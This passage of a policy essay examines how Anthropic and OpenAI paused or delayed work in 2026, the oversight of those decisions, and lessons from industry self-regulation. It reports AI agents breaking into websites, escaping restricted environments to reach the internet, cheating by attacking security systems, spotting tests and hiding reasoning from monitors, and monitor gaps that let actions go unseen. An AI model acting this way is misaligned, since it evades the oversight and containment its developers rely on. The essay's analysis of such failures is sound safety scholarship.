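But a forecast is the hardest kind of evidence for an outsider to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for a future model but could not discuss them because of the redactions. So the public cannot tell whether Anthropic was being cautious or had strong evidence that much faster acceleration was coming.

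Two days after the filing, Zinner could find no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who followed the company's safety documents but did not read its prospectus could easily have missed it.

### What the determination required

In the policy in force, Anthropic lists five plans for a company that has reached the threshold:

- It will complete ambitious "moonshot" research projects on security, looking for unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers.
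- It will reach an "eyes on everything" state, with central logs of all critical development work. AI will search these for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems.
- It will test Claude's behaviour systematically, including by examining the model's inner workings and by attacking its own auditing methods.
- Its internal testers will become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined.
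- It will publish Risk Reports on all of this, subject to review by at least one outside party.

This is a substantial programme, and some of it has measurable targets. For example, an outsider could compare the jailbreaks that staff find with those that bounty hunters find. But Anthropic sets out many of these plans in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments" and promises only to grade itself on them. None of the five plans requires Anthropic to delay a training run or a release until the work is finished.

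Anthropic had made progress on the logging plan before the determination. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. That month, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000 in total. A second system reviewed records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers. This is a serious effort, but the figures cover only agents, while the plan also covers people, and they don't include the number of harmful actions the monitors missed. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of the work.

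It is less clear whether the determination made any particular model "highly capable", the label on which several other provisions depend. Anthropic writes that the threshold is "intended to reflect" its definition of highly capable models, but the threshold covers more than what a model can do. Anthropic can meet the acceleration condition through the progress of the whole company, to which several models, thousands of agents and many researchers contribute.

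On the narrow interpretation, a model is highly capable only if it meets the threshold itself. No released model would then qualify, because Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold and based its determination on future models. On a broader interpretation, the label would also cover the unreleased models that are speeding up the research, since the policy applies the threshold to AI systems that can "dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The narrow interpretation fits the filing better, but the Responsible Scaling Officer decides borderline cases.

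| Provision | What triggers it | Likely effect of the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Security, logging and testing plans | Reaching the threshold | They apply, but no release has to wait for them |
| Compulsory external review | A heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a highly capable model | None until Anthropic accepts that it has such a model |
| Promise to delay when far ahead | A highly capable model that exists or is near, and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | None while a rival may be close |
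| Promise to match careful rivals | A highly capable model that exists or is near, and strong evidence that every rival with one can show it is safe | None without that evidence |

The two promises to delay come closest to requiring a pause. Because Anthropic expects highly capable models, it may already have met the first half of each trigger, but the evidence about competitors makes the second half hard to meet. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic would struggle to show that it has no close rival. Anthropic would also struggle to show that its rivals have their risks under control, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The determination therefore did not require a pause.

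The promise to pause that Anthropic withdrew in February might not have applied on 10 November either, because it depended on an existing model and Anthropic's finding was based on expectations. But if the promise had still been in place, Anthropic would soon have had to choose between security that could withstand state attackers, a pause, and using its escape clause.

### The share sale and its critics

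The amendment of 10 November also set a price for Anthropic's shares. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company and its existing shareholders hoped to raise up to $64.4 billion from the public, with another $26 billion from business partners. The filing disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that total, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. These commitments would make a long pause extremely expensive.

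On 18 November, as the share sale approached, the Future of Life Institute published a statement condemning Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) names the psychologist Steven Pinker and the historian Rutger Bregman among the signatories, along with co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. The signatories want limits on Anthropic's political influence. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable AI while privately telling prospective investors that self-improving AI was their competitive advantage.

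Anthropic's prospectus disclosed part of what Tegmark called private. Mowshowitz read the October version and concluded that "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, was the core of the company's business plan. Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do this, and made clear that it would not slow down alone. So a stronger complaint than secrecy is that Anthropic openly treats this development as both a grave risk and its main source of profit. Its leaders would answer with the collective action argument that they cannot influence a race they have lost.

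### What did the review change?

METR was probably not the reason Anthropic found that it had met the threshold, because the company's own estimates were already rising. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and later at about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model. METR's estimate of about 1.9 times continued the trend by including newer internal models.

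The review may still have influenced the timing. METR finished its assessment on 29 October, and Anthropic's specialists had been discussing the evidence with it for weeks, so the company knew roughly what METR would report when it amended the prospectus on 2 November. Anthropic would have looked bad if METR had reported that progress had doubled while the prospectus did not mention that the threshold was near. But a company about to sell shares has reasons to disclose a known risk even without an outside review. The public record doesn't show how much each of these influenced the timing.

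Neither METR nor Anthropic was quick. METR published its review 83 days after the August report came out. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, it took 118 days to say so. At twice its old pace, the company would have made progress in that time that used to take nearly eight months. It also finished training at least two more models during that period.

The public learned much more than Anthropic had told it. Anthropic deserves some of the credit, since it invited METR in before its policy required a review. Mowshowitz, once sceptical of the Risk Reports, also thought the August one disclosed a lot that the company could have kept quiet. But only METR's review revealed how close to 2 the private figures were. The assessment also changed informed opinion. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's own team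 had not expected a substantial acceleration either, which makes its finding more persuasive.

There is less evidence that the review changed what Anthropic did. After METR's first review, in May, the company planned to revise its February report, and METR then published an updated review that accounted for the expected changes. In November, Anthropic changed its prospectus, and McCandlish promised new safety and security measures and a report on where the company stood against its policy. These were mainly changes to what the company wrote and planned. Four days after METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, the company released Mythos 5.2, on schedule as far as outsiders could tell. Anthropic announced a training delay on 30 November, but the determination had not required one.

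## When companies paused in 2026, what made them?

Anthropic did not have to stop anything when it met its research threshold. But both Anthropic and OpenAI held back training or releases during 2026 without a government order. They did so amid a run of incidents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had been reporting since July. Models under test took unplanned or prohibited actions, and some broke into websites, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

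OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the best test of a conditional promise, because the model reached a threshold that the company had already published.

### What the Critical level required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards during the development of any model that reaches Critical, the higher of its two capability levels, even if the company never plans to release the model. A model is Critical for hacking if, roughly, it can break into many well-defended systems without a person guiding each step, so it could do harm from inside the company.

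When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI has to stop work only if the company's safeguards are inadequate, and its own leaders judge whether they are.

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and let other work continue. It also began monitoring Astra's reasoning wherever the model acted as an agent, including in training.

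That was a good start, because OpenAI had named the threshold before it had the model, treated doubt as a sufficient reason to act, and told the public within a day. But it was still working out the stricter security requirements that summer, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance which work would have to stop.

### The two-week stop and the longer one

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed two more pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. A significant number of other jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems.

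OpenAI said it slowed down because of the break-in at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). But two weeks later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the incident to harden its systems.

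The dates also suggest that the incident triggered the pause. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording suggests, it began by 4 August, before the company made its threshold finding about Astra. Early test results may have played a part, but the finding itself came too late to trigger the pause. It could have been one reason OpenAI held back its largest run, which restarted on 28 August.

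OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Sam Altman explained the slowdown by writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if capabilities outstripped safety.

One of the new rules is itself a small conditional pause, and OpenAI specified it better than its company-wide promise. If the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when nobody is sure, and OpenAI set no comparable default for releasing Astra.

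### How OpenAI decided that Astra was ready

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100 per cent on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen that material in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, separately, gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

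In the same post, OpenAI said its safeguards were sufficient for release. The safeguards had to guard against criminals using Astra to attack others and against Astra attacking on its own.

To guard against criminal use, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests and used classifiers to check conversations. It applied stricter limits to accounts it considered risky, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the refusals, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

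This is a large improvement, but 8.5 per cent of the requests still got past the refusals. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59 per cent.

The classifiers are meant to catch attempts that the refusals miss. If they stopped 95 per cent of those (an invented figure), the chance over ten attempts would fall to about 4 per cent. The safety of the release therefore depends heavily on the later layers, but *Path to Astra* gives a refusal rate only for the first. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card, but did not say what result would have been too poor for release. It was still running a new round of attacks on the safeguards when it called them sufficient.

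The evidence about Astra acting on its own looks stronger. OpenAI gave models hard hacking tasks and left them a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. In another test, when an automated reviewer blocked an action, Astra never tried to get around the block. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something unauthorised.

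Outside testers were less sure. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), an adapted podcast from a careers nonprofit, reports that they told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. It also reports that Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it.

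The clean record OpenAI reported for Astra probably still reflects a real improvement, unless the tests with a tempting shortcut were much easier to recognise than the others. Suppose Astra behaved well whenever it recognised a test, but otherwise cheated as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. If it recognised half the tests at random, it would still have cheated in about 28 per cent of all the tests. The shorter reasoning is a more direct problem for the monitors, because they rely partly on reading it.

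The testers had not found Astra unsafe, and a company that waited for certainty would never release anything. But OpenAI treated doubt differently at the two stages. It took precautions in August because it could not rule out a dangerous ability, then proceeded in September even though the testers, on this account, could not vouch for the model's safety.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

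Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was by then rewriting its framework. OpenAI wanted the rules to cover training as well as deployment, which could make them stricter. But after only one model had reached the Critical level, OpenAI was already changing the text outsiders could use to judge the next one.

### The September pause and its end

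On 20 September, 23 days after restarting its largest run, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. The company said it resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and badly configured services that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring before it resumed. It said the exercise had revealed no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors.

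This pause was useful because OpenAI found and repaired dangerous weaknesses. It also shows that the security requirements OpenAI had considered good enough to restart training in August left serious gaps, although the company says it contained the September incident. The August restart depended on OpenAI's judgment that those requirements were sufficient, and there is no sign that anyone outside the company had to agree.

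OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. For three weeks, the public could reasonably have believed the pause was still in force. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported vulnerabilities they had found in a pilot review earlier that year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

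On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to balance what the model could do against its unauthorised behaviour. This is encouraging evidence that employees can influence a release, though KTVU mentions no threshold or test the model would have to pass before OpenAI reconsidered.

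### Anthropic's summer pause

On 14 August, Anthropic said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its Risk Report. Axios described this as a role reversal, with OpenAI now the more cautious company. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks. The pause followed two incidents that Anthropic had reported in late July, one of which involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic stopped only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks, so other training could continue.

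The two statements are compatible, since a company can do more than its policy requires. But someone who knew the policy's thresholds would not have predicted this pause.

### What did Anthropic delay in November?

News reports of Anthropic's announcement on 30 November disagreed about what the company had delayed. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week delay to a model's release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) refers to a training delay in its headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports both delays but leads with the release.

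Amodei's essay describes separate delays. In the delay of at least six weeks, Anthropic moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also postponed the general release of some new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited the use of one model inside the company while it strengthened its controls. Amodei gave no fixed length for the release delays or the limit on internal use.

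Anthropic delayed pre-training to protect the new model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

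Anthropic's research threshold had not triggered the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, points out that the company's prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a recent decision to delay pre-training "for more than a month". Anthropic did not determine that it had met the threshold until 10 November. It may have acted because it saw the threshold approaching, but its policy did not require the delay.

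Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check the delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training begins. This goes slightly too far, since Anthropic now has embedded evaluators who might be able to look at its plans and computing records. The article accepts that the schedule probably did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody has publicly confirmed the original date, so the public cannot tell how long the delay is.

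The condition for ending the delay is looser still. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress" by January. The company could be satisfied with its progress without having reached any particular level of security. An outsider could have tested a more specific condition, such as a named team of attackers having failed to copy the weights in a month of trying.

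Smaller research projects continued during the delay, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Delaying pre-training alone also does not stop a company from improving its existing models, whereas OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning did restrict that work.

Anthropic added a waiting period, which it called an experiment. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for safety work as soon as the model is approved for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

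A waiting period gives testers time to find problems before the model starts to influence its successors. But safety research can be hard to separate from capability research. A method that stops a coding model from cheating on its tests may also make it a better programmer. Under the experiment, Anthropic decides how to classify such work. Amodei suggested that an evaluator could judge these cases, but according to Tech Trenches, he did not say that anyone would check compliance or publish a log.

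### The pauses compared

| Pause | Was a threshold named in advance the trigger? | Who decided? | Did anyone outside check? | What ended it? | How long did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Yes, OpenAI could not rule out Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI promised outside tests of the model, not approval of the restart | Each job had to meet the new requirements | From 7 August, with many jobs still paused on 18 August |
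| OpenAI: training of models meant for release | Probably not, it followed an incident | OpenAI | No check reported | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest training run | Perhaps in part | OpenAI | No check reported | New safety and security requirements | Until 28 August, start not given |
| OpenAI: most capable models, September | No, an incident | OpenAI | METR and Redwood had not verified fixes from their earlier review | Testing, repairs and better monitoring | 11 days |
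| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra rollout | None reported | OpenAI | No check reported | No condition reported | No end reported |
| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | No, incidents | Anthropic | No check reported | No condition reported | Several weeks |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | No | Anthropic | Evaluators were on site, but no check reported | Anthropic must be satisfied with its progress | At least six weeks, to January |

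### Will companies stop without being made to?

The pauses are evidence that a company in a race will sometimes slow down without being forced to. OpenAI gave up training time on its most important models. Anthropic says it delayed its next model even though it had not had an incident. It had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, when, according to Tech Trenches, which is critical of the company, it held Claude Mythos back from February to June. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

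Incidents seem to explain only some of the pauses. They fit OpenAI's stop in September, Anthropic's in the summer, and probably OpenAI's two-week pause. They do not explain the halt to Astra work on 7 August, which followed from a threshold, or Anthropic's delay in November, unless the year's incidents had made everyone more cautious.

The other half of the sceptical reading is better supported. In every row of the table, the company chose what to stop and set any reported conditions for resuming. No outsider had to agree before work resumed. The Astra halt came closest to the original idea of a conditional pause, but OpenAI had named only the trigger in advance. It decided what counted as adequate safeguards while under pressure to finish the model.

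Both companies were under pressure to show restraint, even though no one compelled them to pause. They were preparing to sell shares to the public, and in July members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the bill would require AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down or suspend their models. A company that expects new rules has a reason to show that it can restrain itself. It is unclear from the public record how much the companies would have restrained themselves without that expectation.

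Every training pause of known length lasted weeks. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. If that is right, a company could pause for six weeks and roughly keep its place, but pausing for a year could put it well behind. Karnofsky had feared that protecting models from state-backed thieves might require pausing for years. A company's willingness to pause for six weeks is little evidence that it would pause for that long.

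Investors did not seem alarmed by the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, according to Tech Trenches, but index funds were due to buy the stock that day, so the essay may have had little to do with the rise. A pause that costs a company little on the stock market is easier to repeat, which is good for safety, but it is weaker evidence of what the company would do if pausing were expensive.

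In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the industry to slow down, but considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects the company to notice and stop if it can't. The promise to stop may be sincere, but it names no capability, test or safeguard, so nobody outside Anthropic could tell when the company should stop. The company's 2023 policy at least set five tasks and a pass mark.

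## Can publicity do the work of a veto?

Outsiders cannot check Amodei's promise to stop, but they can read Anthropic's Risk Reports. Since February 2026, these reports have had to provide much of the assurance that the promise to pause used to give. In each one, Anthropic has to say how much risk its models pose, how much they add to the risk from rivals' models, and why it is going ahead. It also has to cover models it uses only internally, if it judges that they could be significantly more dangerous than its public ones. GovAI wrote that no other frontier company explained its decisions in such a structured way.

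### The case for letting the company go ahead

Karnofsky argued that Anthropic's staff would write more honest assessments once a finding of danger no longer meant a pause. Under the old policy, an assessment had to show either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards met the required standard. A Risk Report only has to describe the risk, however high it is.

A company's honest description of its risks is useful to anyone who can act on it. Employees can refuse to work on a project that their company calls dangerous. Investors can sell, customers can switch suppliers, and legislators can quote the company's assessment when they propose a law. These people learn very little from a promise to pause while the company keeps finding that its models are below the threshold. GovAI adds that Anthropic can use a Risk Report to warn that it considers the risk from the whole industry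 unacceptable, even if it decides to proceed.

Karnofsky also hopes that companies will compete on the quality of their reports. He accepts that no policy text can make a report good, but outsiders can compare two companies' reports and ask why one leaves so much out.

A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows what this argument needs. Suppose a company has a dangerous model. If admitting the danger would force it to pause, it admits it 20 per cent of the time, and then stops. If it may proceed, it admits the danger 90 per cent of the time, and other people's reactions then make it stop with probability k. Disclosure stops more dangerous models than the promise did when

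0.9k > 0.2

or in other words when k is above about 22 per cent.

But k also affects how candid the company is. If warnings regularly led to lost customers or blocked releases, the company would have much the same reason to play down danger as it had under the promise. Suppose k rose to 60 per cent, and the company then admitted the danger only 30 per cent of the time. Disclosure would stop 18 per cent of dangerous models, slightly fewer than the promise did. Disclosure can therefore replace a pause only if someone ensures that the company stays honest when a warning could lose it customers or block a release.

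GovAI objects that Anthropic still mostly reports on itself. The company sets its own safety goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact, which GovAI calls "grading its own homework". The vague figure for acceleration in the August report shows how much discretion this gives the company. GovAI also expects that a pause by a leading company would be hard to ignore, while far fewer people would respond if the company reported that the risk was unacceptably high and released the model anyway.

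Anthropic argues in its defence that no well-established organisations exist to do broader reviews. Karnofsky adds that a reviewer chosen by the company would have a lot of credibility, so Anthropic would find it hard to rebut an unreasonable verdict without revealing secrets. Both points are fair, but GovAI replies that Anthropic could help such organisations develop by committing to work with them, which would show them there was demand.

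### Answering for a decision and paying for it

Political scientists divide accountability into two parts, which Andreas Schedler called answerability (the duty to explain and justify a decision) and enforcement (the power to punish a bad one) in a 1999 essay. Mark Bovens later described accountability as a relationship between a person and a forum, such as a court or parliament. The person has to explain their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may then face consequences.

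A government minister in a parliamentary system must explain their actions to members of parliament, who can ask questions and vote the government out if they dislike the answers. Anthropic explains its actions in its Risk Reports. External reviewers can ask questions and pass judgment, but other readers have no right to a reply, and neither group can impose a penalty.

Answerability goes further than transparency because it requires a company to answer questions it did not choose. A company could publish a 200-page report and ignore every question about it. METR's questions to Anthropic had some effect even with no penalty for ignoring them, but METR could not insist on a satisfactory answer.

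### From a published warning to a changed decision

Suppose a company reports that its new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, and that its filter still fails too often. The report can stop the release only if people read it, believe it and have a reason to act. They must then do something that would hurt the company more than a delay would, and do it before anyone misuses the model.

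Customers have the least reason to act. People avoid a car with faulty brakes because they could be hurt in it. If a stranger uses an AI model to make a weapon, a bank that uses the same model to process loan applications is hardly worse off than anyone else, and it would bear the whole cost of switching.

Investors have money at stake, but a warning about a dangerous ability is also evidence that the product is powerful. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met its threshold for automated research, and the share sale still went ahead. Competitors may take the same warning as a reason to hurry.

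Employees understand the warnings best and can act within days, as OpenAI's researchers did over GPT-6.1 Astra. But many own shares in their company, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff used their power to bring Altman back. Legislators could impose the largest penalties, but they usually take months or years, so a warning in 2026 might not lead to a law until 2028, too late to affect the model it was about.

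None of these people will act on a report they don't believe. Johnston, in a Harvard working paper, wrote that companies describing their own environmental and safety records all have the same incentive to conceal bad news and exaggerate good news. A private certifier alone does not solve the problem, because investors then need a reason to trust the certifier. Johnston then asked what role legal liability for misleading statements should play. Such liability may help explain why Anthropic disclosed its November determination in its share prospectus.

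### What the chemical industry's promise achieved

The American chemical industry began a large experiment in self-regulation in 1989. Public trust in it had collapsed, partly because of an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people. The main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. Each company set its own targets and sent the association a yearly assessment of its own progress, signed by the chief executive. A member of the association's board called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000, the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

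King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database to which American factories above a certain size must report their emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and between 130 and 160 of those companies were members. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

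Members polluted more than comparable companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster. In one analysis they improved more slowly, but King and Lenox were cautious about that result because it was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between companies. This stricter method could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left the programme during the period, and there were few of those. Neither method gave any sign that membership helped.

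King and Lenox warned that a programme of this kind could act as a "smoke screen". If good and bad companies all sign the same code, outsiders find it harder to tell them apart. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds that the whole industry often suffers when one company fails, which gives each company less reason to make an effort of its own.

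Anthropic's current policy resembles Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, in that the company sets many of its own goals and grades itself on them. The code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could have complied by using less office paper. Anthropic's goals are more specific, but most of them also describe work to do rather than a level of safety to reach.

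An AI safety programme would be harder to evaluate than the chemical industry's. Because thousands of factories reported their emissions every year, King and Lenox could discover that the chemical programme was not working. Nobody has a comparable measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and there are only a handful of frontier developers to compare. A useless AI safety programme could therefore look successful until a disaster happened. However, the public can tell the leading AI companies apart more easily than it could 160 chemical companies, so it is harder for one of them to escape notice.

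The same study contains some evidence that publicity helps. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, while factories had to report them publicly. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox attributed the improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production. If he was right, publishing measured emissions did more good than publishing promises.

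Outside criticism also seems to have changed the programme. By October 2002, according to the Duke Chronicle, the industry had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credited his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. This was a success for publicity, but it came 13 years after the programme began.

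King and Lenox contrasted the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where an industry body assesses the plants. That body twice passed its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" to impose penalties, meaning people with no stake in the industry who can find out what each company is doing.

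### Promises made under an inspector's eye

An existing regulator can make voluntary promises more reliable. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities that committed to regulate themselves were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. Those with a poor record of obeying the law were less likely to follow through.

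A plausible explanation for the finding about threats is that a company that volunteers wants to improve, while one that promises under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Close inspection differs from a threat because it continues after the promise is made. If it covers competitors, it also helps with the collective action problem, because a careful company has less reason to fear that others are being careless.

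AI companies made several of their 2026 promises, including the White House accord, while legislators were considering binding rules. This threat is less direct than a regulator's warning to a particular factory, but it is still a reason to doubt a promise made mainly to keep such rules away. The finding about past conduct is easier to apply, because outsiders can check how a company has treated its earlier commitments. The finding about inspection is harder to apply because Clean Air Act inspectors enforced existing legal limits, and Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could support such enforcement but not replace it.

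### Who picks and pays the auditor?

Outside audits can fail even where a regulator exists. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chose and paid. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. But plants often paid less for an audit than the pollution readings alone would have cost, so some auditors were presumably not taking them all.

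Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year. Plants under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average.
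- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal standard. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or 80 per cent. Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

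Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and these same firms reported more honestly when the plant did not choose and pay them. Anthropic's conflict rules mostly screen out people with ties to the company. A reviewer could satisfy all of those rules and still know that the company will decide, with the Trust's approval, whom to invite next time.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. They thought the parts depended on one another. A higher fee alone would not stop a plant from paying an auditor on the side, and spot checks would do little if plants could still choose auditors known to be lenient.

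AI companies could copy most of this design. They could pay into a common fund, let someone else assign the reviewers, and have a second team repeat a sample of the tests. Random assignment would be difficult, though, because only a few groups can evaluate frontier models, while Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms. Two teams measuring the same chimney should also get similar readings, but two competent teams can honestly disagree about what an AI model can do. A bonus for matching the second team might then reward reviewers for giving the expected answer.

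The plants also had a reason to respond that AI companies mostly lack. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. Better audits helped because they gave accurate information to a regulator that already had the power to act on it. The regulator was also willing to take part in the experiment, and 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* describes how the researchers continued to promote their findings within Indian government agencies.

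### A stopping rule that other people apply

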